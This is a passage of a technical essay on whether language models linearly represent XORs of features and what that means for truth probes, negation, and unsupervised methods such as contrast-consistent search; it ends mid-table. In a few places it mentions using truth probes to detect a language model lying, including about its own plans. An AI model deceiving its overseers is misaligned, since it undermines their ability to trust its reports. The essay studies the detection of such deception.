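The same experiments give some evidence that models are selective about which combinations they compute. Some prompts contained three assumptions, only one of which described the same event as the claim. Adding or removing "not" in that assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in another assumption. How well the XOR's representation transferred between prompts also depended on whether the events matched. If the model compared negations in the same way for every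 pair of sentences, the representation should transfer whether or not the events matched.

### Computing combinations in advance

None of this explains the XOR of two unrelated features. The pseudonymous writer gwern suggested that a model might compute many such combinations early, before it is clear which will matter, and then use later layers to select the few that suit the prompt. In the first layers, a token's activations contain little information about the rest of the text or the task. Gwern compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network transforms the input in many ways and training adjusts only a readout.

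Marks's shuffled model, where no XOR was readable, counts against a literal version of the comparison. But gwern's idea needs only that training favours a broad supply of combinations. It leads to several predictions:

- XORs without a clear use should disappear as a model approaches perfect prediction.
- They should also fade under training that encourages sparsity, or under distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
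- Architectures that carry a summary of earlier text forward should compute fewer of them.
- Deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt and at adapting to new tasks.

The last prediction is the most informative, because deleting a by-product that no later layer uses should not harm learning. XORs could fade in a sparser network even if they were by-products, since features there also have fewer chances to mix by accident.

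Marks considered a related possibility, that the MLP layers up to about layer 5 compute the XOR of any two features and later layers compute new features only when there is a reason to. He called this "wacky" but plausible. It would explain the XOR of "Alice" and "not", since both features come from single words, but not obviously the XOR of "Alice" and the statement's truth, because a model probably needs more layers to work out whether a statement is true. In another version he mentioned, models compute XORs among features that pass through the same attention head.

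### Names, and combinations of neighbouring words

Research on natural conjunctions offers a more concrete reason for models to combine features in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a language model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers whose input is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. These layers distinguished American football, baseball and basketball players with 86% accuracy.

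An additive code is a poor format for this task. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no evidence that someone called Michael Duncan does. The team considered a two-step mechanism they called "hash and lookup". First, the model gives every full name its own vector, nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, including names that share a first name or surname. Later layers then map the vectors of known athletes to their sports. The first step does not depend on who is famous, and the team expected even a random MLP to do it reasonably well.

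To test it, they compared the average MLP output for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" with the average for the recombined names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". In an additive code, each output is the sum of a first-name part and a surname part, so the two averages are equal. In most of the layers they were far apart, though still closer than for arbitrary names. The pure version of the mechanism also failed other tests. Known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones, and probes could partly read the sport before the lookup should have begun. The team concluded that a mixed version might be correct.

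Later layers seem to build on these conjunctions. The team measured how much each neuron responded to a full name beyond the separate effects of its two parts, using the same four-term difference that defines the interaction term. In the median case, about 23% of the interaction that reached the sport readout came directly from neurons that had created it, which suggests that some neurons pass on or develop conjunctions from earlier layers. Disabling one neuron that responded to baseball players raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284.

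Hashing could explain why has_true XOR has_banana is readable. In that dataset, each text ends with two adjacent words, such as "true banana" or "false shed". If early layers give each pair of neighbouring words its own vector, the four endings no longer form a parallelogram, and a probe can read their XOR. The XOR would then be a by-product, useless to the model itself, of a generally useful operation, so this explanation falls somewhere between the two kinds.

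This account fits Marks's main experiment less well. "Alice" and "not" are several words apart, and he read the activations at the full stop, so a model does not need to treat these separate tokens as a name.

### Why the habit would have to stop

Marks raised a problem for any explanation that models compute arbitrary XORs because they are useful. Training cannot have rewarded has_true XOR has_banana specifically, so the model must have learned a general rule such as "compute many XORs". But once *a* XOR *b* is readable, the same rule would combine it with *c*, and so on. This would happen even if three-way XORs were useless, because the two-way XORs in his experiments were already useless. To avoid it, the model would need some way to tell basic features from derived ones.

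Shah's suggestion about "not" avoids the difficulty. If the rule is "take the XOR of everything with *not*", applying it twice gives (*a* XOR *not*) XOR *not*, which is just *a*. The rule therefore never produces XORs of many features, but it does not cover XORs with "banana".

Other evidence suggests that models treat negation more selectively. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses causal tests to trace how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process phrases such as "not an amphibian". Attention moves information about "not" to the concept it negates, and the model then mainly constructs a representation of the negated concept. In "Alice: The city of Lyon is not in France", "not" negates the location, so this mechanism does not require combining "not" with "Alice".

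For other features, Shah thought the model would not need to keep track of which are basic, because derived features reduce the loss less and training would devote fewer resources to them. Under weight decay, for instance, a model might use large weights only for the features that matter most. Three-way XORs would be even less useful and might never develop. Marks replied that the difference in weights would itself record which features are basic, and that researchers might be able to use it to find them. Shah accepted that description but did not find it surprising.

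By this point Shah and Marks disagreed mainly about what to expect. Shah expected models to contain both useful and incidental XORs, and warned that it is hard to know what helps to predict the next token. Marks had expected few XORs of either kind and wanted to know whether models compute them because they are useful or only incidentally, which we cannot tell from probe accuracy.

### From readable to used

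Even an intermediate result that a model ought to need can be readable for other reasons. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer trained to find a given digit of a number in a given base. An obvious method is to divide the number by a power of the base, round down and take the remainder. In the trained network, probes explained 96% of the variance in the rounded quotient. But the intermediate quantities were also substantially readable before training.

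The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues split into SAE features helps show what tests of use can reveal. Their headline result is that removing 54 features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's output flipped 27% of answers. Over five resamplings of the data, with 23 features in each set, removing such shared features flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random ones. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

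The gap between what a probe could read and what the model used was real, but smaller than the headline result suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model did depend on it. The weakness was choosing features only by how closely they aligned with the probe. When the selection also accounted for how active each feature was, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6% of answers.

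Half of the study's sets of statements were negated, so its truth feature is an XOR, even though the study was not designed to test XORs. The result is therefore further evidence that models use XORs with a natural meaning.

It also shows two problems for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment with "Alice" XOR "not". First, an SAE may discard the relevant signal. When Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe for code that cheats its tests, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, and removing SAE features barely affected the original probe. A faint interaction term could easily be lost in the same way. Second, the features that matter to a logistic-regression probe, the kind Marks used, can depend on the penalty on large weights. A probe for truth stayed at least 98% accurate on its training data whatever the penalty, but the strongest penalty left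 only about four of its thirty most important SAE features unchanged, so there may be no single answer to which features such a probe uses.

### Do the effects of features add up?

If later layers need combinations of features, the effect of removing two features together should differ from the sum of their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (October 2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and removed 384 random subsets of them, recording a score for the language model's behaviour each time, such as its preference for the correct verb form. They fitted an additive model to the scores for 256 of the subsets and tested its predictions on the other 128.

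The main tests covered six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The additive model typically left 1.5–8% of the variance unexplained at the later layers that Ma and colleagues used for most comparisons. It left 11–32% unexplained at the earliest layers they sampled. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

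Interactions mattered more when the researchers added features than when they removed them. They steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published directions, spread over many layers, and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and the pairwise model 39%.

These interactions arise after the point of intervention. By construction, the edited activations are a sum of fixed vectors, some present and some removed, so they contain no interaction term between the chosen features. If the rest of the model were linear, the effects would add up exactly. The results therefore show that later layers combine features and can do so without a stored XOR. Both findings bear on Shah's argument. Models do need combinations, and the need seems to be greatest in the early layers, where gwern expected models to compute them. But a model that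 can form a combination when it needs one has less reason to store it in advance.

The trend with depth only weakly supports gwern's view. An early layer has more nonlinear steps after it, which would increase the interactions even if that view were wrong. When Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE features with random mixtures of the same features, the unexplained share also fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons.

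### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have removed or steered along the XOR of two unrelated features in a language model and measured the effect on its output. In the closest experiment, Arora and colleagues removed interactions between months that the task did not require and found little change in accuracy.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) intervened on a learned interaction in OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained a network to predict what an SAE had failed to reconstruct, partly from products of the SAE's features, and then decomposed that network's activations into 7,500 further features. He chose the feature that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion, and fixed its activation at several values. The effects on formal, casual, emotional and neutral words were not additive (p = 0.027). However, the reported interaction effects were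 below 0.001, and he had picked the feature for its sensitivity to these conditions. Formality and emotion also combine naturally in word choice, so even a stronger result would be weak evidence about a combination like "Alice" and "not".

A direct test could reverse the XOR signal in the model's activations. In the earlier formula for the average activations, *c* + *a* *u* + *b* *v* + *ab* *w*, with *a* and *b* equal to +1 or −1, subtracting 2*ab* *w* does this and leaves the other terms unchanged. If *w* overlaps with *u* or *v*, the experimenter should use only the part of *w* orthogonal to both, or the edit will also change how strongly *a* and *b* are represented. Repeating the edit at later layers would stop the model from rebuilding the XOR from the two features.

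Such a test needs a control with random vectors of the same length. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), steering five models along a direction for negation often added or removed a negation in the output. Random directions of equal length never added a negation, and they removed one in at most 8% of cases. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has low salience, so an edit of natural size might have no visible effect even if the model uses the XOR. A much larger edit could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

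Choosing what to measure is harder. One option is to give the model a task that requires the XOR. A prompt could show several texts ending in "true banana", "true shed" and so on, each labelled by whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" occurs, and ask for the label of a new text. If the model relies on an XOR it has already computed, reversing the interaction term should change its answers. The same edit should have little effect when the labels depend on "true" alone. This experiment would also test gwern's prediction about learning from examples in the prompt.

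A positive result would show that a model can use the XOR, but not that training produced it for that purpose, because later layers can learn to use a by-product. Comparing training checkpoints could help distinguish these possibilities. If the XOR became readable long before editing it affected the answers, it probably began as a by-product.

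## Why do linear probes still generalise?

Researchers often train a probe on one kind of text and use it on another. For example, they might train a truth probe on short statements about geography and apply it to a chatbot's medical advice. Marks argued that if a model linearly represents the XOR of any two features, such a probe should fail even if the new texts differ only slightly from the training texts. In practice, probes often keep working, and their accuracy tends to fall gradually as the difference grows.

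Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to detect *a* on data where an unrelated feature *b* is always absent. In that data, *a* XOR *b* has the same value as *a*, so both fit the labels equally well, and the probe will generally use both. If they are equally salient, the probe gives them equal weight. On texts with *b*, *a* XOR *b* is the opposite of *a*, so the equally weighted signals cancel and the probe does no better than chance.

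Before this argument, researchers had little reason to worry about a feature that never varies in the training data, because a constant cannot be correlated with *a*.

### What a weaker XOR costs

Basic features seem to be more salient than their XORs, and Shah suggested two ways this might help the probe generalise. Training might make the probe rely almost entirely on *a*, though he guessed that this was not the explanation. Or the probe might use both signals, with *a* strong enough to outweigh the XOR when they disagree. Marks had already said in his original post that greater salience would reduce the problem but not remove it.

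A short calculation covers both possibilities. Take the earlier formula for the average activations, leave out the constant, and write the strength of each term separately:

*h* = *A* *a* *u* + *B* *b* *v* + *G* *ab* *w*.

Here *a* and *b* are +1 or −1, and *u*, *v* and *w* are perpendicular vectors of length 1. *A* is the strength of feature *a*, and *G* is that of the interaction. A simple probe's weights are the average activations of the training examples with *a* = +1 minus the average of those with *a* = −1. If *b* = −1 in every training example, the weights are proportional to *A* *u* − *G* *w*.

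On inputs without *b*, this probe's score is *a*(*A*² + *G*²). On inputs with *b*, it is *a*(*A*² − *G*²). The margin, meaning the distance between the average score and the cut-off, is therefore multiplied by

(*A*² − *G*²) / (*A*² + *G*²).

This factor is also the parallelism of *a*, because the direction of *a* is *A* *u* − *G* *w* without *b* and *A* *u* + *G* *w* with it. The table gives calculated values for *A* = 1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 along every direction:

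| Strength of interaction, *G* | Parallelism | Accuracy without *b* (as in training) | Accuracy with *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | 99.98% | 8% |

Shah's guess about the first possibility is right for this kind of probe, which gives the XOR a weight in proportion to its strength. He is also right about the second. If *a* is twice as strong as the XOR, every average score stays on the correct side of the cut-off, so without noise the probe makes no errors. But Marks is right that the XOR makes the probe worse. The probe loses 40% of its margin, more than the "slightly less confidence" Shah expected, and with noise its accuracy falls from about 99% to 91%.

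High accuracy on the training distribution doesn't show that a probe will still work when *b* changes. Accuracy there rises as the interaction gets stronger, because the XOR also predicts the correct answer as long as *b* stays fixed.

If *u* and *w* are not perpendicular, the margin shrinks by a different factor, but the probe's answers still reverse exactly when the interaction is longer than the feature's own effect. This is because the dot product of *A* *u* − *G* *w* and *A* *u* + *G* *w* is *A*² − *G*² at any angle. Yang and colleagues prove a related result. If the cut-off lies midway between the two class averages of the new texts, the margin on those texts is half the distance between the averages, multiplied by the parallelism.

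Changing the text usually changes many features at once. Suppose that a hundred other features stay fixed in training, and that each has an interaction with *a* that is a tenth as strong as *a*, all along perpendicular directions. By the same calculation, changing ten of these features leaves 90% of the margin, changing fifty leaves half, and changing all hundred leaves nothing. So weak XORs, each harmless alone, can together account for the gradual decline that Marks considered typical, and can also make a probe fail completely.

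### Faint signals with little noise

The calculation so far assumes equal noise in every direction and a probe that ignores noise. Logistic regression, which Marks used, can put large weights on a faint signal if there is little noise along the signal's direction. Signal-to-noise ratios then replace salience in the calculation, and the factor becomes (*S*² − *T*²) / (*S*² + *T*²), where *S* is *A* divided by the noise along *u*, and *T* is *G* divided by the noise along *w*.

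For example, suppose *a* has strength 1 and noise 0.5, and the XOR has strength 0.1 and noise 0.05. The XOR is ten times weaker, but both have a strength-to-noise ratio of 2. The XOR barely affects a difference-of-means probe, whose accuracy is 97.8% without *b* and 97.6% with it. The probe that accounts for noise reaches 99.8% in training but falls to 50% when *b* appears.

In Marks's results, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" had low salience, but his probes read it almost perfectly, so its signal-to-noise ratio must have been high. Low salience alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a fitted probe will transfer. Penalising large weights helps, because a probe needs large weights to use a faint signal. The same kind of penalty favours the single feature over the XOR in Newgas's toy layer. With a strong enough penalty, a regression probe's weights approach the difference of means.

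### Is this a new kind of failure?

Shah did not think the problem was new. He and his colleagues had described similar failures in a paper on goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. In one example, an agent trains in a game where monsters are almost always present and picking up shields helps it score. When the monsters are gone, it still collects shields. As in Marks's argument, a feature that hardly varied in training changes at test time.

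Marks thought the agent in that example came to value both shields and high scores because the two were correlated in training. He predicted that if shields had been useless in training, with monsters still present, the agent would have ignored them later. The XOR problem arises without any such correlation between basic features, even if *b* is constant and every other feature is independent of *a*.

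Marks conceded that one could call *a* and *a* XOR *b* "spuriously correlated" in the training data. Shah said he would describe it exactly that way and saw no reason for a sharp distinction. Marks saw a practical difference, because researchers can look for a few suspicious features and balance the data for them, but he did not see how anyone could do that for arbitrary Boolean functions of all the features they don't care about.

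A researcher can keep a difference-of-means probe for *a* from using *a* XOR *b* without finding or labelling the XOR. The probe's weight on the XOR depends on how often *b* is present in training, and it is zero if *b* is present in half the examples with *a* and half of those without. Balancing a hundred unrelated features this way takes a hundred conditions, one for each. Larger combinations add more conditions, since *a* XOR *b* XOR *c* also requires balancing the XOR of *b* and *c*, but varying the features independently meets all of them at once.

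The harder part of Marks's worry remains, because researchers can only vary features that they have thought of and can produce. Someone who wants to detect a model's lies about its own plans may have no examples of such lies, and so no way to balance the features that distinguish them. Shah and Marks both relied on the expectation that the strange XORs would not be salient enough to matter, but that depends on the features.

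### Truth and negation

Marks trained a truth probe on statements beginning with "Alice:", and it worked well on statements beginning with "Bob:". Another, which he trained on statements without "not", did much less well on statements with it. In both cases, probes could almost perfectly read the XOR of truth and the feature that differed (the speaker's name or the presence of "not"). So we can't predict whether a truth probe will transfer just from whether the XOR is readable. According to the formula, transfer depends on how strong the XOR is compared with truth.

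Other researchers had already seen truth probes fail on negated statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure with two directions. True statements differ from false ones along both, but the difference along the second reverses when a statement contains "not", while the difference along the first stays the same. A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses a mixture of the two, and the second direction pushes its predictions the wrong way on negated statements.

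The second direction is an interaction term. If *a* is truth and *b* is negation, the first direction is *u* and the second is *w*, up to sign. One reader of the paper pointed out that the second direction corresponds to the XOR of "is true" and "is negated", and asked whether the first might also involve an XOR with some feature that the training data held constant, such as being in French. One of the researchers replied that they could not rule this out, although the direction had carried over to new topics, new types of statement and other punctuation marks. Bürger and colleagues' linear classifier was right 93.8% of the time in 52 scenarios in which a language model might lie.

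*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their training procedure. The procedure fits a truth direction by least squares on labelled affirmative and negated statements, and a separate direction for polarity (whether a statement is negated) by logistic regression. A final linear classifier then combines the scores along the two directions. Because the classifier is linear, the polarity score can shift the cut-off for truth but cannot reverse the truth score. The protection against reversal comes from fitting the truth direction on statements of both polarities.

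The strength of the interaction depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. They measured AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC of 0 means the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

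Poulis and colleagues also estimated how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of the two directions:

| Layer | General truth direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| middle layers | larger | smaller |

If we treat these shares as *A*² and *G*², the parallelism is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The formula predicts that a probe trained only on affirmative statements will be reversed at layer 7, near chance at layer 12 and successful in later layers, which roughly matches the transfer results. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so the two equally strong directions they found may be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

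Early probes may capture whether a claim would be true without its "not", which is the XOR of truth and negation. For "Chicago is not in the United States", early layers may associate Chicago with the United States before "not" has had its effect. A probe that reads this XOR will give reversed answers on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity, but polarity alone could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones, because all affirmative statements have the same polarity.

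In those layers, it is more natural to call the match between city and country the basic feature and truth the derived one. Either description fits the geometry equally well, because each of the three quantities is the XOR of the other two, up to negation.

The same reversal appears in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) put each fact into four forms (true or false, affirmative or negated) and compared the model's average activations. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. A probe along the affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. Using the average of the two directions instead raised the AUC on negated facts to 0.954. Under the formula, a parallelism of −0.415 means that the interaction was about 1.6 times as strong as the general truth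 direction.

Vicidomini then looked for the direction along which true and false versions of a statement differed most, without using the labels for truth or polarity. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the interaction and 0.157 with general truth. The formula predicts this, because the differences for the two polarities are proportional to *A* *u* − *G* *w* and *A* *u* + *G* *w*. If we ignore which sentence in each pair is true, the direction that accounts for most of these differences is that of the larger term. Searching for the most prominent contrast can therefore yield an XOR instead of the intended feature.

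This may also affect another of his results. When Vicidomini used the same method on pairs from one dataset of facts, its AUC was 0.792, compared with 0.854 for an ordinary probe. On a mixture of two datasets, the gap was much larger, 0.638 against 0.841. He concludes that the truth direction varies with topic, which would be an interaction between the two. That is plausible, but the method may exaggerate the effect by favouring the interaction over the part that all topics share.

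### How strong are interactions elsewhere?

Few researchers have measured parallelism and transfer together in language models. Zeng and Wang (2026) did so in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, using LLaMA and Qwen models that played a guessing game. In each round, the model saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf", answered "left" or "right", and was told whether it was correct. Occasionally a hidden context changed without warning, which reversed every correct answer. In some sessions but not others, the models inferred the change from a single mistake and answered correctly for other words.

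Zeng and Wang trained linear probes to tell which word was shown and which context applied. To test transfer, they trained the word probes in one context and tested them in the other, and trained the context probes on two of the words and tested them on the other two.

| Feature | Sessions | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after transfer | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word | without inference | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.95 |
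| word | with inference | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| context | without inference | 78.8% | 75.4% | 0.41 |
| context | with inference | 86.2% | 85.0% | 0.50 |

The same interaction between word and context affects both parallelism values, but by very different amounts. For the sessions without inference, the formula gives an interaction about 15% as strong as the effect of the word and 65% as strong as the effect of the context, so the context shifts the activations only about a quarter as much as the word does. An interaction disrupts the weaker feature more, which is one reason why a probe for a prominent feature, such as the presence of a particular word, can transfer well even if its XORs are readable.

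This interaction is probably stronger than most, because the right answer in the game depends on the XOR of the context and the word's group. In line with this, the parallelism of the context was higher just before the word appeared than just after, when the model had to combine the two.

The context probes also transferred better than the formula predicts, with accuracies of 75% and 85% after transfer rather than the roughly 63% and 71% expected from their ordinary accuracy and parallelism. This may be partly because each probe was trained on two words, so interactions specific to one word partly averaged out. Noise in the estimated averages also makes directions look less parallel than they are.

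Training can change the strength of an interaction. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on records of the game, the context's parallelism rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and accuracy after transfer rose from 59% to 67%. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 76%. They also trained models only to make each feature's directions more parallel, not to predict the game, and the share of sessions with inference still rose to 43%.

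Yang and colleagues offer a theory of how strong the interaction is in a linear network, trained on inputs and targets that may each contain an interaction. They measure its strength as the squared length of the interaction divided by the squared length of the feature's own effect. After training, this ratio inside the network is the geometric mean of the input and target ratios. If the interaction is as long as the feature's own effect in the inputs and a tenth as long in the targets, the ratios are 1 and 0.01, so the network's ratio is 0.1 and its parallelism is 0.82. If either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, the parallelism is 1.

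A language model's targets are the next tokens, so the theory suggests that two features will interact strongly if their combination changes what comes next, and weakly if their effects on the text are separate. A claim's truth and the presence of "not" jointly affect how the text continues, but truth and the name "Alice" mostly do not. That would explain why Marks's truth probe transferred between names but not to negations. But the theory is only a rough guide. Yang and colleagues find that with ReLU units, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and even purely additive targets may not remove a strong interaction in the inputs.

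### Training a probe that transfers

The most effective precaution is to vary the other features in the training data. If *b* is present in a fraction *q* of the examples, independently of *a*, the XOR's weight in a difference-of-means probe is multiplied by |2*q* − 1|. The weight falls to 80% of its full value when *b* is present in 10% of the examples, to 50% when it is present in 25%, and to zero when it is present in half.

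Even a few training examples with *b* can improve accuracy a great deal if the probe rescales by noise. In the first table's worst case short of a reversal, where *A* and *G* are both 1, accuracy on inputs with *b* is 50%. If a tenth of the training examples have *b*, accuracy rises to 62% for a difference-of-means probe and to about 90% for a probe that rescales by noise. The XOR signal now varies among examples with the same label, so the second probe gives it less weight. When *b* is constant, though, this kind of probe is more exposed to a faint XOR than a difference-of-means probe is.

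Probes can generalise well when trained on varied examples, as in the bilingual contrasts that Yang and colleagues tested in Gemma 4. In the unmodified model, the difference vectors between English words and their translations had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.21, yet probes trained on 40 word pairs were 94% accurate on 40 others. If each difference is a shared vector plus an unrelated part specific to the word, a cosine of 0.21 means that the word-specific part is about twice as long as the shared vector. Averaging over 40 pairs shrinks the word-specific part to about 0.3 times the length of the shared vector, so the average has a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared vector, compared with about 0.45 for a single pair.

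Where some examples of each condition are available, researchers can also measure parallelism directly by computing the difference of means in each condition and taking the cosine between these differences. They should do this at several layers, because in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same training data gave a reversed probe at one layer and a good one at another. Small samples bias the cosine towards zero, so researchers should compare a low value with the values from random halves of the data within one condition.

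Another way to measure an interaction is to predict the activations from the features, rather than the reverse. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of features, leaving out one at a time and recording how much the unexplained variance increases. Its features include speaker identity and syntax, but the list could also include the product *ab*. The increase from leaving out *ab* would put the XOR on the same scale as *a* and *b*, which probe accuracies do not. It would measure salience and not the signal-to-noise ratio, so a small value would be most reassuring for probes trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

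The decisive check is to train the probe without one whole condition and then test it on that condition. A random split would have given the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues almost perfect scores. The test should report accuracy as well as AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the effect of *b* overlaps with the probe's weights, adding *b* moves all the scores up or down together, so the probe can rank every example correctly even though its cut-off is in the wrong place. Subtracting each condition's average activations corrects the cut-off but does not remove the interaction, which averages to zero within each condition if half the examples have *a*.

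## What remains when a feature is removed but its XOR is not?

Researchers sometimes delete a feature from a model's activations to stop a classifier from using it or to test whether the model relies on it. A simple method is to split the inputs into those with the feature and those without, then subtract each group's average activation from the activations in that group. Both groups then have an average of zero, so logistic regression can't separate them, but the feature's XORs with other features can remain.

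Take the toy model in which the third number is 0.1 when "Alice" and "not" are both present. Statements without "not" average (1, 0.5, 0) and statements with it average (1, 1.5, 0.05). Subtracting these averages gives:

| Features present | Before | After | Score with weights (1, 0, −40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, −0.5, 0) | −1 |
| "Alice" only | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
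| "not" only | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, −0.5, −0.05) | 1 |
| both | (2, 2, 0.1) | (1, 0.5, 0.05) | −1 |

The scores in the last column are positive exactly when the XOR is true. We can also still tell whether a statement contains "not" if we look only at "Alice" statements, where the third number is 0.05 with "not" and 0 without it. In the other statements the difference has the opposite sign, so it averages out over the whole dataset.

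The same happens in the general formula, *c* + *a* *u* + *b* *v* + *ab* *w*. If *a* = +1 for half the inputs in each *b* group, subtracting each group's average removes *c* and *b* *v* and leaves *a* *u* + *ab* *w*. Among inputs with *a* = +1, *ab* *w* equals *b* *w*, so *b* can be read again.

In Marks's city statements, for example, probes could no longer read has_not after he subtracted each set's average, but they could still read its XOR with has_alice and its XOR with label. On "Alice:" statements, has_not XOR has_alice is the opposite of has_not, so a probe that reads this XOR accurately there has recovered the feature that Marks removed.

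### A search for truth that depends on an XOR

The method at the centre of the original dispute uses the same subtraction. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model takes to be true without relying on human labels, which may be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
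2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference between the two texts would be their last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability *p* of being true, by minimising [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))]².

The consistency term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term penalises the trivial solution of giving every text a probability of 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

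Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The average was 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer was equally common, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS.

The truth of a text like "Are cats mammals? Yes" is, up to negation, the XOR of the correct answer and the appended one. CCS can work only because its normalisation removes the appended answer but leaves this XOR. If the activations were just a sum of one vector for the appended answer and others for properties of the question, normalisation would make the activations for the two texts in each pair identical, and CCS could not distinguish them.

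Other XORs besides truth also survive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss is equally low for any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and let the probe output *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss when its answer to every question is *h*.

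This result, their Theorem 1, describes what the loss permits. It does not show that a linear probe can produce these outputs or that training would find them. To produce them, the probe would have to read the XOR of *h* and the appended answer from the activations.

### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Each prompt contained a review and the words "the sentiment of this example is", followed by "positive" or "negative". The modified version added "Banana" after that for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The researchers read activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla-70B. They ran each method with 50 random seeds. For CCS, the seed changed only the probe's starting weights.

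With the random words added, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two simpler unsupervised methods, PCA and k-means clustering, also found the random word. Logistic regression with labels still recovered the sentiment, so it had not disappeared from the activations.

The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means still found the right answer when the task was to identify a text's topic, because the topic was more prominent than the random word.

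A more realistic distraction was a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, which is again an XOR, rather than track her opinion as such.

### Why more normalisation is not an easy fix

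Let *s* be the appended answer, *t* the sentiment of the review and *d* the random word, each +1 or −1 and all independent. The activations can contain a term for each feature and for each product:

| Term | What it encodes | Differs within a pair? | After CCS's normalisation | After normalising each word's texts separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | appended answer | yes | gone | gone |
| *t* | sentiment of the review | no | remains | remains |
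| *d* | random word | no | remains | gone |
| *st* | whether the text is true | yes | remains | remains |
| *sd* | XOR of answer and word | yes | remains | gone |

CCS needs a direction along which the two texts in a pair have opposite scores. After normalisation, *st* and *sd* both provide one, and the probe tends to learn whichever is stronger. Shah pointed out that it was unclear how more normalisation could help, since the intended target is an XOR of the same kind. A procedure that removed every XOR with the appended answer would also remove truth.

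Normalising each word's texts separately removes *sd* and keeps *st*, but only a researcher who knows about the distraction can do this. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to find these groups automatically in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels *s*, *st* and *sd*, then sort the averages into clusters and apply the usual normalisation within each cluster. If the clusters match the random words, this gives the result in the last column of the table.

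On Mistral-7B, this recovered much of the lost accuracy:

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
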